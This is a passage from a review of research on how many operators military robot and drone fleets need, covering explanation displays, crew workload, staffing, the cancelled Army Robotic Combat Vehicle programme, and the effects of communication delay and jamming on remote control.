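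In the 2016 paper *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested how much it helps operators when software explains its recommendations. Participants directed simulated uncrewed vehicles, and the software recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, its first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. The basic display showed the plans, a fuller one added the software's reasoning, and the fullest also showed predicted outcomes and uncertainty. Participants made better decisions when the display showed more, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

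More detail appeared to do harm in a study of drone supervision. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people 90-second videos of a simulated search by four drones. The drones sometimes changed their behaviour, for example by flying lower and slower in mist, and explained why. Some explanations were wrong. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and started to follow it. The participants were 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. The paper does not report that any of them were soldiers.

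When two events happened at once, 64 percent of the online workers given short explanations understood both, compared with 48 percent of those given detailed ones. The comparison is weak because different people watched different videos, and with only 78 people spread over five videos, a handful of people could account for the gap. But the result is consistent with an earlier test of 26 students, in which 83 percent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

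Workload was also higher when events coincided. Median scores on the NASA Task Load Index were 66 and 72.5 for the two videos with one event, and 86 and 84.5 for the two in which two events coincided and one drone was wrong. In the fifth video, two events coincided but viewers did not have to look back and forth between the map and the drone video, and the median was 74. Switching between views may therefore account for much of the extra workload.

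Switching also affected whether people checked what the drones reported. More than 80 percent of the online workers looked at the drone's video, or said they wanted to, when there was one event, but only about 20 percent looked at both videos when there were two events and one drone was mistaken. The experienced participants also trusted the drones too readily, and five of the seven accepted the drone's false report of a person.

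Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the drones' mistakes, but their experiment cannot show this because every video included explanations. Their design also gave a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This reduces clutter, but it gives the operator the least information to check when a drone is wrong with high confidence. In one video, a drone reported mist that was not there, and its confidence was high enough that the explanation left out the details.

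Mercado's participants chose between plans, while Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's had to follow several drones in a moving scene, which probably explains much of the difference. A station can show a few words beside each robot during monitoring and the full reasoning when the operator has to approve a plan. The monitoring display should also include evidence the operator can check, such as a small image of what may be a person. Confidence ratings did little to help people use imperfect alerts in the earlier experiments, so "ground beyond wall not yet seen" is probably more useful than "73 percent confident", because the operator then knows what to look for.

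### Maps, video and mixed reality

A map shows where the robots are, but an operator may need video to see whether one has found a person or a tree stump. Many video feeds are hard to follow because the operator has to match each one to a symbol on the map. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, the drones and their video panels had matching colours, but some people still lost track of which video came from which drone. One missed events while looking from the map to the video.

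The U.S. Army's Wingman programme spread the map and video across several people's screens. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes an October 2018 exercise at Fort Benning, Georgia, in which one Army crew and one Marine crew each operated a single armed robot vehicle from a control vehicle. The commander, the robot's driver and its gunner each had a display they could customise. All three could open the same map, which showed planned routes and the areas the sensors could see, and the same live video, which was marked with the camera's direction. The gunner could keep the video open while the robot's driver worked from the map. Urgent alerts appeared at the top of every screen.

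Over four days, the crews trained in a classroom and a simulator, then practised on a range with and without live ammunition. An engineer drove each control vehicle, and eight service members, the first troops to operate the system, used the other stations. Schaefer and colleagues collected the crews' comments on the displays, controllers and training. Comments from two crews can help identify a confusing button or missing information, but the Army would have to time crews on different layouts to find out which one helps soldiers notice problems sooner.

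Wingman is also the only one of these display trials to report using serving troops:

| Trial | Display | Participants | Serving troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaefer and colleagues | Separate map and video displays for one robot | Two crews, eight people | Yes |
| Adams and colleagues | Virtual reality model of the site | Two system developers | No |
| Agrawal and Cleland-Huang | Map with a panel of video feeds | 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience | None reported |
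| *FleetScape* | Mixed reality model with a flat map and status list | Six drone pilots in the main study | None reported |

An operator can see what still needs doing more quickly from a list than from a map. The OFFSET commander had a list of plays in progress on the left and a list of hazards on the right, with each hazard marked to show whether anyone had dealt with it. A list does not show when two vehicles are heading for the same gap in a wall, so selecting an entry should highlight the vehicles on the map.

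An adaptive display changes automatically when the operator is busy. Adams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Heard and colleagues (2020), in which people did several tasks based on supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. The system estimated their workload and changed how much it automated or how it interacted with them, and their overall performance improved. In the OFFSET exercise, which used the same type of estimate, stress could look like physical effort. A station that hid information whenever the estimate rose might therefore hide it from an operator who was frightened but coping well.

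Automatic changes can also disorient people. Early versions of *FleetScape*, a mixed reality interface for supervising drones, turned and zoomed the scene to follow the drone the operator selected. Pilots could take control faster, but said they lost their sense of the wider mission. The final version moves the view more gently and puts a marker above the selected drone.

In *FleetScape*, the operator wears a headset that shows a three-dimensional miniature of the site, including the buildings, the drones and their routes, in the real room. A flat map, a status list and a camera view float nearby. In the main study, six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated building inspections by 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each. The experimenter paused the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked questions such as why a drone had stopped and how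 many were likely to stop in the next minute.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status, out of 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress, out of 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

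As the fleet grew, it covered more points, but the pilots knew less about the drones. An army that judged the interface only by the area inspected would choose 15 drones. *FleetScape* concludes that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while maintaining their awareness, but most of the loss in awareness of drone status had already occurred at ten. The sample is small, and larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so the pilots had more faults to follow as well as more drones. The pilots used only this interface, so the results cannot show whether the three-dimensional model worked better than an ordinary screen.

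The pilots also intervened more often with five drones than with 15. With five, one pilot described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, the same pilot concentrated on keeping the drones safe, and another ran through a mental checklist of coverage, collisions and batteries. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for actual flights, and one said he would fly 15 only in a simulator. Two pilots asked for a way to group drones by building, so they could monitor and command each group as a unit. That would make the interface more like the OFFSET plays, though the operator would still need a quick way to see which drone in a group had stopped and why.

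## Deciding how many people the control crew needs

The pilots in *FleetScape* supervised simulated drones, so nobody had to carry a drone outside, change its battery or keep bystanders away from the landing area. A control ratio usually leaves out this work because it includes only the people at the controls. An army that plans its crews from the ratio alone will send too few soldiers, so it is safer to list the jobs first and then check which ones the software actually does.

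| Job | What software can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Propose plans | Decide what the robots are for, and coordinate with other units |
| Driving or flying | Follow a route and avoid solid obstacles | Judge doubtful ground and free stuck vehicles |
| Sensors | Point cameras and mark possible targets | Check the marked images and look for what the software ignores |
| Weapons | Track and aim | Decide whether to fire, and reload |
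| Analysis | Sort and count reports | Work out what the reports mean |
| Launch | Take off | Transport, unpack and arm the vehicles |
| Recovery | Return to a set point | Fetch the vehicles that do not come back |
| Repair | Report a fault | Find the cause, replace parts and change batteries |
| Local security | Raise an alarm | Guard the crew and the control vehicle |

Some automation removes work, such as steering a robot along a route over easy ground. Software that marks possible targets only changes the work, because a soldier has to check the marks instead of searching the video. A drone that flies home when its battery is low moves work to the soldier who changes the batteries.

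Suppose one operator keeps 12 drones in the air, each drone flies for 20 minutes, and a battery change takes 5 minutes. The ground crew has to change 36 batteries an hour, which keeps three people constantly busy. If better software lets the operator run 24 drones, the ground crew grows to six. The control ratio has doubled, but the number of drones per soldier has risen only from 3 to 3.4.

### Two operators for every robot

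At Fort Carson in 2020, two control vehicles ran four robots, and each robot needed one person to drive it and another to operate its sensors and gun, according to Breaking Defense's *Robots & Puddles*. Brig. Gen. Richard Ross Coffman, who directed the Army's armoured vehicle modernisation, said the Army wanted "one human controlling 12 robots" by 2035. The Fort Carson robots were experimental stand-ins, and Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that they used the chassis of the M113, an armoured personnel carrier.

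The trial gave good reasons for keeping both operators. The robots could find their own way round rocks and tree stumps but could not tell a shallow puddle from a deep hole, and the soldiers could use waypoints only to a very limited extent. The drivers had no sound from the robots and could not feel a slope or soft sand, which made driving harder than it would have been from inside. The target recognition software worked well only when a robot stood still, so the second operator had to search for targets whenever it moved.

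The operators were also sending reports and arranging the evacuation of casualties. The Army therefore considered putting an experienced non-commissioned officer (NCO) over each pair of robot teams, to oversee the four operators and deal with the rest of the unit. That would make five people for two robots, or 2.5 people per robot. Reaching one person for 12 robots would require a thirtyfold improvement in that ratio.

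Coffman was surprised that soldiers said they needed only about 30 minutes to learn to operate the robots. That is encouraging for the design of the controls, but it doesn't mean half an hour prepares anyone to run several robots. The platoon trained for two weeks and did a week of live firing before it spent two weeks manoeuvring.

By autumn 2023, officials were discussing a more modest ratio. Michael Cadieux, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said the immediate question was whether one operator could control two robots, according to DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’*. One soldier had told Cadieux that he could control several robots and their payloads with a mouse and keyboard, as he did in a video game. This was the soldier's own estimate, and losing track of a vehicle has less serious consequences in a game.

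Off-road driving remained a problem. After a June 2024 software assessment, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Army still planned to choose one manufacturer around March 2025 and equip the first unit in fiscal year 2028.

In early March 2025, industry sources heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the Robotic Combat Vehicle competition, but the Army halted the programme before awarding the contract. On 1 May, the general in charge of ground combat programmes emailed staff that development would stop, according to unnamed sources in Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. One Army source gave two reasons, neither related to crew size: the service wanted robots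 and software from several firms, and it did not want to pay one firm almost $3 million per vehicle.

*Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts* reports that two senior defence officials confirmed to Defense Daily that development of the Robotic Combat Vehicle had been cancelled. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the decision "a real mistake" and urged the Army Secretary to review it, according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. The Congressional Research Service interpreted the halt as a move in a different, cheaper direction. That is compatible with the officials' account, because an army can cancel a vehicle and still want the capability it was meant to provide.

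The decision to cancel the Robotic Combat Vehicle appears to have stood. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* lists the "cancelled Robotic Combat Vehicle" among several American setbacks with larger ground robots. The Army has picked companies to develop other ground robots, for resupply and for breaching obstacles, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts*. A supply robot may need no gunner, so even if one soldier could control several of them, that would not show that one soldier could control several armed scouts. When development of the combat vehicle stopped, having one soldier control two vehicles and having one control 12 were both still goals.

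### Claims of one person and many drones

Drone makers and governments have claimed much higher ratios of aircraft to operators. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 reprint from *The Economist*, covers small Ukrainian swarms. Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced its own trial in September 2026. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* describes footage of the Atlas system from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV.

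| System | What was shown or reported | Source of the claim | Operators | Support staff disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, Ukraine | A first success with one scout and two bombers; tests with up to 25 drones | Press report for the three drones, the company for the 25 | One for the three drones | None |
| British Army test bed | Eight weeks of experiments with eight aircraft | The laboratory that delivered it | Not stated | None |
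| Atlas, China | Film of drones striking in a zone with three targets; a claimed capacity of 96 | State television | One | None |

The Ukrainian claim is the smallest and describes the operator's job most clearly. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. The same article says that even the smallest drone can require up to six people to control and maintain, unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Swarming software can cut the number of pilots, but someone still has to arm and launch each bomber. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, mainly because the radio networks are hard to scale up.

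Dstl's announcement is useful evidence that the British Army has flown a swarm outside the laboratory. It cannot support any control ratio, because it does not give the number of operators for the eight aircraft.

Atlas needs more people than the one operator claimed for 96 drones. Each launch vehicle carries 48 drones, so 96 drones require two launchers, and the system also has a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Even with only one soldier in each vehicle, the crew is four, not counting anyone needed to reload the launchers. Nobody outside Chinese state media and its affiliated experts has verified the claimed capacity of 96. The ratio of drones to operators is also a poor guide to how well the operator can oversee them. If all 96 drones attacked within two minutes and the operator had to check each one, the operator would have 1.25 seconds per drone.

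One OFFSET team, from the defence company Northrop Grumman, published a fuller account of its crew in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. At the programme's last exercise, in November 2021, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Four other roles supported that user. The commander planned the mission, and a health engineer watched the network and diagnosed faulty robots remotely. A field operations officer organised deployment, recovery and safety, and a field support team collected the vehicles and prepared them to go out again.

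The team settled on these roles over five large exercises by finding out how much one person could handle without becoming overloaded. It expects to need less field support as the technology matures, and it attributes the operations officer's role partly to short battery life and the safety rules for large tests. But field support had already limited the size of the fleet. The system was required to support 250 vehicles at once, and the team never reached that number in an official exercise, for reasons it describes as logistical rather than technical.

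### Giving the robot to somebody who already has a job

Armies can also avoid adding an operator by giving the robot to a soldier already in the vehicle. In the mid-2000s, the U.S. Army planned platoons of three light tanks that shared one robot, with nobody assigned to run it. The gunner seemed the best choice because, in a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded less often than the driver or the commander. Even so, the simulated gunner sometimes had to deal with the robot instead of looking for targets.

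*The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control* (Joyner, 2006) tested the idea with 20 university students. They sat at a simulated gunner's station with a robot control screen beside it. In each 15-minute scenario, they had to find 10 enemy and 10 neutral targets around their own vehicle and answer a spoken question roughly every 33 seconds. They did this under four conditions: with no robot, while watching video from a robot, while managing a robot that drove itself and stopped to scan for targets, and while driving a robot by hand.

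| Robot task | Local targets found, out of 20 | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 22.4 |
| Watching its video | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| Managing a self-driving robot | 10.0 | 35.5 |
| Driving it by hand | 9.3 | 43.0 |

Gunners who drove the robot found 31 percent fewer targets around their own vehicle. When the robot drove itself, they still found 27 percent fewer, so automating the driving recovered only about a seventh of the loss. Managing the robot meant checking its images, marking targets on a map and sending reports, all of which required the gunner to look away from the ground outside. Gunners who only watched the video had a smaller loss that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058), but with 20 participants, this result is weak evidence that watching is harmless.

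Students also did worse at the robot's mission when they doubled as the gunner. With the self-driving robot, they found 68 percent of its targets, compared with 80 percent when they managed only the robot. Along the route, they found only 35 percent of the targets when the robot drove itself, but 52 percent when they drove it, perhaps because driving forced them to watch the road.

The participants were not soldiers, and a trained gunner might do better in every condition, but a real gunner would also have to cope with a moving vehicle and possibly more than one robot. The loss is large enough that a commander who gives the gunner a robot should have somebody else watch the ground nearby. The job then requires a second person again, just as the infantrymen in Afghanistan needed a partner to look around while they used a controller.

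### Own robots, shared robots or separate jobs

A crew with several operators can divide the work in three ways. Each operator can supervise particular robots, all the operators can share responsibility for all the robots, or each can do one kind of task for the whole fleet.

An advantage of sharing robots is that no robot has to wait for a busy operator while another operator is idle. The simple queue model used earlier gives a rough estimate of the gain. Suppose two operators each have their own robots, requests take an average of 60 seconds to handle, and each operator is busy 70 percent of the time. A request then waits 140 seconds on average. If whichever operator is free takes the next request from either group of robots, the average wait falls to 58 seconds.

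However, the free operator may know nothing about the robot that needs help. If catching up adds 10 seconds to each request, the average wait returns to 140 seconds. If it adds 20, both operators are busy 93 percent of the time, and the average wait rises to nine minutes. A sensible compromise is to let operators keep their own robots and have a colleague step in only when a request has waited too long.

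People sharing robots also duplicate work. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced Israeli drone operators watched a building and reported vehicles that came and went. With two aircraft and no special tools, pairs missed about as many vehicles as single operators. But pairs reported 15 percent of the vehicles more than once, compared with 5 percent for single operators. They also took 10 minutes to get the mission running steadily, compared with 6 for single operators. The pairs described the work as so calm that it was boring.

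With three aircraft, the extra people were worth having, because three operators missed 1 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving, while a single operator missed 3 percent despite having software tools that the team lacked. But the team took 13 minutes to settle down, compared with 3.5 for the single operator, and reported a quarter of the vehicles more than once. With four aircraft, single operators felt lost and some ignored one of the video feeds, while the teams of four talked incessantly. The study's target is two aircraft per operator, with a third when necessary. It tested only a handful of people in each arrangement, so the choice between two and three depends heavily on the mission.

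Having one person drive and another look for hazards worked well for a ground robot inspecting a border fence. The pair missed 3 percent of the obstacles and 2 percent of the hazards on the fence. One person doing both jobs missed 6 and 5 percent, and took 9 seconds to identify a hazard instead of 3. When the same people only watched the cameras, each could observe five robots and miss 4 and 3 percent. This is a good case for specialised observers, though only three people did the one-person tests, and five robots would still need drivers or software that could replace them. Dividing the work also caused delays, because an observer who saw a hazard had to tell the driver to stop.

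In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 novices work alone and 32 work in pairs to clear simulated bombs and mines. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs had six robots that searched buildings for bombs. The rest had 14 robots, six for searching buildings and eight for sweeping for mines outdoors. The members of each pair saw the same map, could message each other, and decided for themselves how to divide the work.

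Adding a second operator raised the average number of mines cleared only slightly, from 28 to 30.5. Most of the mines were near the entrances to the buildings, so the rest were harder to find and mattered less. The benefit was a lower workload. In the 14-robot version, each member of a pair answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone did, and reported 27 percent less time pressure. A planner who counted only cleared mines would remove the second operator, leaving the crew with less time to answer the commander.

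Pairs in which one person took charge of most of the mine-sweeping robots found more mines, with a strong correlation of 0.89. There was no such link for bombs. The mine result comes from only eight pairs who chose their own roles, so we can't conclude from it that assigning roles would help. The pairs that found more mines may already have been better at organising themselves.

Whetten and colleagues then used a computer simulation to examine how an operator's spare time affects robot performance. In their model, a robot's performance rises while an operator attends to it and falls otherwise. An operator at full capacity reaches each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum acceptable level. An operator with spare time can step in sooner and keep performance well above that level. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after the model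 deducted 20 percent for the time the two spent communicating.

The model's best result came with operators half idle, but that figure depends on the model's assumptions. The model also omits mistakes and the disruption of switching between robots. The experiment with people did not test whether spare time improved the robots' work. Leaving operators some spare time is still sensible for a military crew, because an operator who is free when an alert arrives can use all the available time to respond.

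### Handovers and tired operators

A robot passes to a new operator when a shift ends, when its current operator becomes overloaded, or when it moves into another unit's area. Maj. Gen. Curtis Buzzard, who commanded the Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence, told DefenseScoop that soldiers need to be able to hand over targets and equipment easily across a formation. Software can transfer control in a moment, but the new operator needs longer to understand the situation. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* lists loss of orientation, higher workload and poorer communication among the drawbacks of switching.

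At handover, a robot may have received an order to go round an orchard but not yet confirmed it. The outgoing operator knows that a reply is pending. If the handover covers only the robot's position and battery, the new operator sees a stationary robot and may send a different order just before the first one takes effect. The outgoing operator should therefore say what each robot is doing, what it is supposed to do next, which orders are unconfirmed and which alerts are still open. The new operator should repeat this back before taking control, one robot at a time.

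The station also has to show who is in charge of each robot. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, two operators could send the same robot contradictory orders, and it followed whichever came last. That was harmless in a simulation, but the station for an armed vehicle should accept orders from only one named operator, while letting anyone in the crew stop the vehicle.

There is much less evidence on fatigue. Operators in the Israeli study who checked the health of five aircraft against a paper list found the work exhausting in less than an hour. They could later supervise more aircraft with clearer displays, so part of the problem was how the information was presented, not the length of the shift. Joyner's scenarios lasted 15 minutes, and Whetten and colleagues analysed the first 20 minutes of each session, so neither study shows what the same person would notice in the seventh hour of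 a night shift.

Rotating people between tasks may relieve boredom, but every change requires a handover. If a handover takes 5 minutes, changing seats every hour uses 35 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and changing every two hours uses 15. To help choose the interval, a trial could compare how many planted faults crews miss early and late in a full shift, with and without rotation.

### Filling the seats around the clock

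A seat that must always be occupied needs 168 hours of work a week. A soldier who works five eight-hour shifts supplies 40, so the seat needs 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people. Four robots with two operators each have eight seats and need 34 people. With one operator for every two robots, the same four robots have two seats and need nine people.

Those totals leave out support staff. Suppose the crew also needs a supervisor, a technician and two guards at all times, however it runs the robots. In the field, the crew might have to work 12-hour shifts every day, which takes only two people per seat.

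| Crew for four robots | Seats | People, five 8-hour shifts a week | People, 12-hour shifts every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two operators per robot | 8 | 34 | 16 |
| The same, with support | 12 | 51 | 24 |
| One operator per two robots | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| The same, with support | 6 | 26 | 12 |

Cutting operator seats by three-quarters only halves the whole crew. Even that reduction is possible only if the remaining operators can cope without more technicians or analysts. The totals are also correct only if any operator can fill any operator seat. If the two seats in the smaller crew require different qualifications, each needs five people, and the number of operators rises from nine to ten. None of the figures includes leave, illness or training.

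A small crew also has less room for absences. On the 12-hour roster, if one of the four operators falls ill, the other three have to work 16 hours a day to keep both seats occupied, whereas in the crew of 16 the others would each work about 50 minutes more a day. An army that can manage with one operator per two robots could use some of the saving to add a third seat for an operator who has no robots and helps whoever falls behind. On the five-day roster, this would raise the number of operators from nine to 13.

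## Preparing for delayed, jammed or lost communications

A spare operator can take over robots from a busy colleague only while the control station can reach them. Hills, distance and jamming, in which an enemy transmits radio noise on the same frequencies, often weaken a link before they cut it. Different link problems tend to break different steps of oversight first:

| Link problem | What the operator sees | Step that fails first |
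|---|---|---|
| Delay | Smooth video, but a robot that responds late | The order takes effect too late |
| Reduced video quality | A blurred or jerky picture | Understanding what is there |
| Intermittent contact | Video that freezes and jumps, and unconfirmed orders | Deciding whether to repeat an order or wait |
| Complete loss | A last picture and position that no longer change | Noticing anything new |

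Repeating an unconfirmed order is a sensible reaction to intermittent contact, but it can cause mistakes. Suppose the operator tells a robot to move forward 20 metres, gets no confirmation and sends the order again. If the robot received both orders, it moves 40 metres. Orders that name a destination instead of a distance avoid this, as does software that numbers each order so that the robot can ignore a repeat.

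### How far a robot travels during a delay

At 30 km/h a robot covers 8.3 metres a second. With a half-second round-trip delay, it moves about 4 metres before a correction can take effect. If the delay is the same in both directions, the robot is already 2 metres further on than the video shows, and it covers another 2 while the command travels. Each second the operator takes to react adds another 8 metres, and the robot then needs further distance to brake.

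The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's *Test Operations Procedure (TOP) 02-2-546 Teleoperated Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV) Latency Measurements* (2017) explains how to measure these delays. Testers put a clock in front of the robot's camera and film the control station's screen beside a second, synchronised clock. The difference between the two readings is the video delay. They also time the full loop, from the operator's input to the visible response on the screen, and subtract the video delay to find the command delay. The procedure quotes a military standard that allows 250 milliseconds for the full loop for steering a vehicle and 100 milliseconds for controlling a weapon.

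In the procedure's sample results, the video delay from one robot's camera alone was longer than that. It averaged 309 milliseconds in the laboratory and 410 at a range of 400 metres, where single readings ran from 194 to 550. A robot moving at 30 km/h travels 1.6 metres during the shortest of those delays and 4.6 metres during the longest, so a test report that gives only the average leaves out the worst cases. Testers also have to make sure that no other radio signals will interfere, so a robot can pass this test and still have far longer delays when somebody is jamming it.

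How much delay an operator can tolerate depends on the task. Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Robot Interface*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, collected experiments with these results:

| Delay | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 170 ms | Driving in a simulator | Significantly worse control |
| 225 ms, compared with 8 ms | Pointing at targets | 64% more time and 214% more errors |
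| Over 500 ms | Inserting and extracting an object remotely | Significantly slower work |
| Over 1 s | Tracking in three dimensions | First loss of performance |

The last two results come from the same study, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of two. Driving is more sensitive to delay than most tasks because it needs constant correction. A driver watching delayed video responds to errors that have already changed. If the robot drifts left, the driver steers right, and by the time the video shows the robot back on course, it has gone too far right.

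Remote driving can deteriorate abruptly as communication delay increases. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, had a program steer a simulated car along marked lanes at 30 km/h, using only delayed video and the car's speed. They made 30 runs under each of six conditions. With 150 milliseconds of added video delay, the program completed every route, and with 225 milliseconds it completed fewer than half. Delaying the commands as well made the failures worse at the same video delay.

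The extra 75 milliseconds add only 0.6 metres of travel. A human driver might learn to anticipate the delay, which the program could not do, so 225 milliseconds is not a limit for soldiers. But an army that tests its robots only at 150 milliseconds might get no warning of what happens at slightly longer delays.

Slowing down is the simplest remedy for delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a real vehicle that took up to 750 milliseconds to respond to steering, partly because of the steering system itself, and concludes that it is safe below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.2 metres in 750 milliseconds, the same distance a robot at 30 km/h travels in half a second. That conclusion rests on only about 250 seconds of recorded steering.

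A control station could apply the same idea automatically by lowering the robot's top speed as the delay grows. If the crew can accept 2 metres of uncorrected travel, the limit is 29 km/h with a delay of 250 milliseconds, 14 km/h with half a second and 7 km/h with a full second. Estimates of how speed and lane-keeping error change with delay are a better basis for the limit than a fixed distance. Cole, Crean and colleagues (2024) made such estimates in *Evaluating Mobility Performance of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, combining simulator data from three types of vehicle on three courses with delays of up to a second.

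When the delay exceeds about one second, operators usually stop steering continuously, according to Chen and colleagues' 2006 review. They move the robot a short way, wait to see where it has ended up, and move it again. Suppose an operator drives a robot 100 metres at 2 metres per second. With no delay, the drive takes 50 seconds. With a 2-second delay and steps of 5 metres, the operator waits 20 times and the drive takes 90 seconds. If every one-minute intervention lengthened in the same proportion, the vehicle that runs alone for 9 minutes would have an interaction time of 1.8 minutes, and fan-out would fall from 10 to 6. A planner who used interaction times measured over a good link to plan for a delayed one would therefore assign too many vehicles.

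An unpredictable delay can be worse than a long one, because operators start to oversteer and repeat commands. Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, advise designers to keep a delay constant if they cannot shorten it, and to train operators to work with it. All but one of the experiments they reviewed that compared fixed and variable delays favoured fixed ones. The station can even out the delay by holding back frames that arrive early, but this makes the picture older on average. Holding frames back makes sense only if the total delay stays well below the level at which the crew starts to lose control, given how abruptly Khalil and Kwon's program failed.

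A predictive display calculates where the robot should be, given the commands so far, and draws that position over the delayed video. In one experiment in the 2006 review, people with such a display finished a navigation task 17 percent faster and had a fifth as many collisions. Their display also showed distances to obstacles in three dimensions, so prediction may not explain all of the improvement. The calculation also can't account for mud that isn't in its input data. The predicted robot should therefore look different from the real one, perhaps as an outline, or the operator may believe that a stuck robot has moved.

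### What to give up when the video suffers

A weak link carries less data. The data rate of uncompressed video is the number of frames per second, times the number of pixels per frame, times the number of bits per pixel. A link with half its normal capacity can carry half as many frames or half as many pixels per frame, and the better choice depends on what the operator is doing.

Operators perform worse when the video frame rate is too low. Chen and Thropp (2007), in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 frames a second for many tasks, with acceptable performance at around 10. Slightly lower rates may be enough for ground robots. In one remote driving test in the 2006 review, drivers did no worse at 7.5 frames a second than at 30, and another team recommended at least 8. Handling objects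 remotely became harder at 5 or 6 frames a second and almost impossible below 3. Mellinkoff, Spydell and colleagues, in *Investigation of Minimum Frame Rate for Low-Latency Planetary Surface Teleoperations*, found that people took longer to find targets with a rover at 4 frames a second than at 5 or 6.

These figures also depend on the robot's speed. At 30 km/h, a robot moves 0.8 metres between frames at 10 frames a second, but more than 4 metres at 2 frames a second.

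In the study that recommended 8 frames per second, low frame rates slowed the drivers and raised their workload, but did not significantly change how many navigation errors they made or how many targets they identified. Taking more time seems to protect accuracy, which is good for a soldier with one robot. But when a soldier has eight robots, the extra time spent on one will make the other seven wait longer.

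When a robot stops and reports a warm shape in a treeline, one sharp image is more useful for identifying it than smooth but blurred video, even if the image takes five seconds to arrive. In an experiment that Prewett and colleagues list, people choosing among five combinations of resolution and frame rate most often picked high resolution with a low frame rate. The control station could switch automatically, favouring frame rate while a robot moves and resolution once it stops.

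### When several links fail

Lost links add to the operator's interruptions, and in a large fleet they are common even if each link is reliable. Suppose a crew has 12 vehicles, each connected 95 percent of the time, and the links fail independently. All 12 are connected 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²), so at least one is disconnected 46 percent of the time, and two or more are disconnected 12 percent of the time.

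How much lost contact interrupts the operator depends on the length of the gaps, which a requirement for 95 percent availability does not specify. At 95 percent, each vehicle is out of contact for three minutes an hour. If that is a single gap, the fleet produces 12 alerts an hour. If it is six gaps of 30 seconds, the fleet produces 72. At 20 seconds per alert, including the return to earlier work, the alerts take up 4 minutes of the hour in the first case and 24 in the second.

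Jamming also invalidates the assumption that links fail independently. If one jammer cuts off all 12 vehicles together 5 percent of the time, the average number disconnected is still 0.6. But the crew has contact with every vehicle for 57 minutes of the hour and with none for the other three, when extra operators cannot help.

When 12 vehicles lose contact at once, sending the operator 12 separate alerts makes things worse. The station should group losses that are close together in time and place, for instance within 10 seconds and in the same valley, into one message such as "12 vehicles lost contact at 14:06. 9 stopping, 3 returning. Robot 7 was 80 metres from friendly troops." Robot 7 needs its own line because its closeness to friendly troops makes it urgent under the earlier method of sorting alerts by harm and time left.

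For a parked robot, the station can wait 10 seconds before it reports a lost link, since many interruptions will have ended by then. It should report the loss immediately if the robot is heading towards a boundary.

A group alert may hide the loss of a robot destroyed during the jamming, because that robot also loses contact. When the other 11 reconnect, the station should break up the group and report the one that is still out of contact.

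### Showing how old the information is

A frozen picture of an empty track looks very like a live one. A robot's symbol on a map can also look current when its position is old. If robot 3 was moving at 3 metres per second when contact failed 40 seconds ago, it could now be anywhere within 120 metres of its symbol. The station should show the age of the position beside the symbol ("40 s") and shade the area the robot could have reached, or just the stretch of its route if it can't leave the route.

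A position report's age has to be counted from when the robot measured its position, not from when the message arrived. A report held at a relay for 40 seconds is already 40 seconds old when it reaches the screen. The robot and the control station need synchronised clocks to calculate this. In Khalil and Kwon's system, the vehicle stamped the time into a small patch of every video frame so that the receiving computer could work out the frame's age. Their program also braked the vehicle if the frames became too old. A control station could similarly help human drivers by showing a coloured border when the video is late and stopping the vehicle automatically when the video is too old to steer by.

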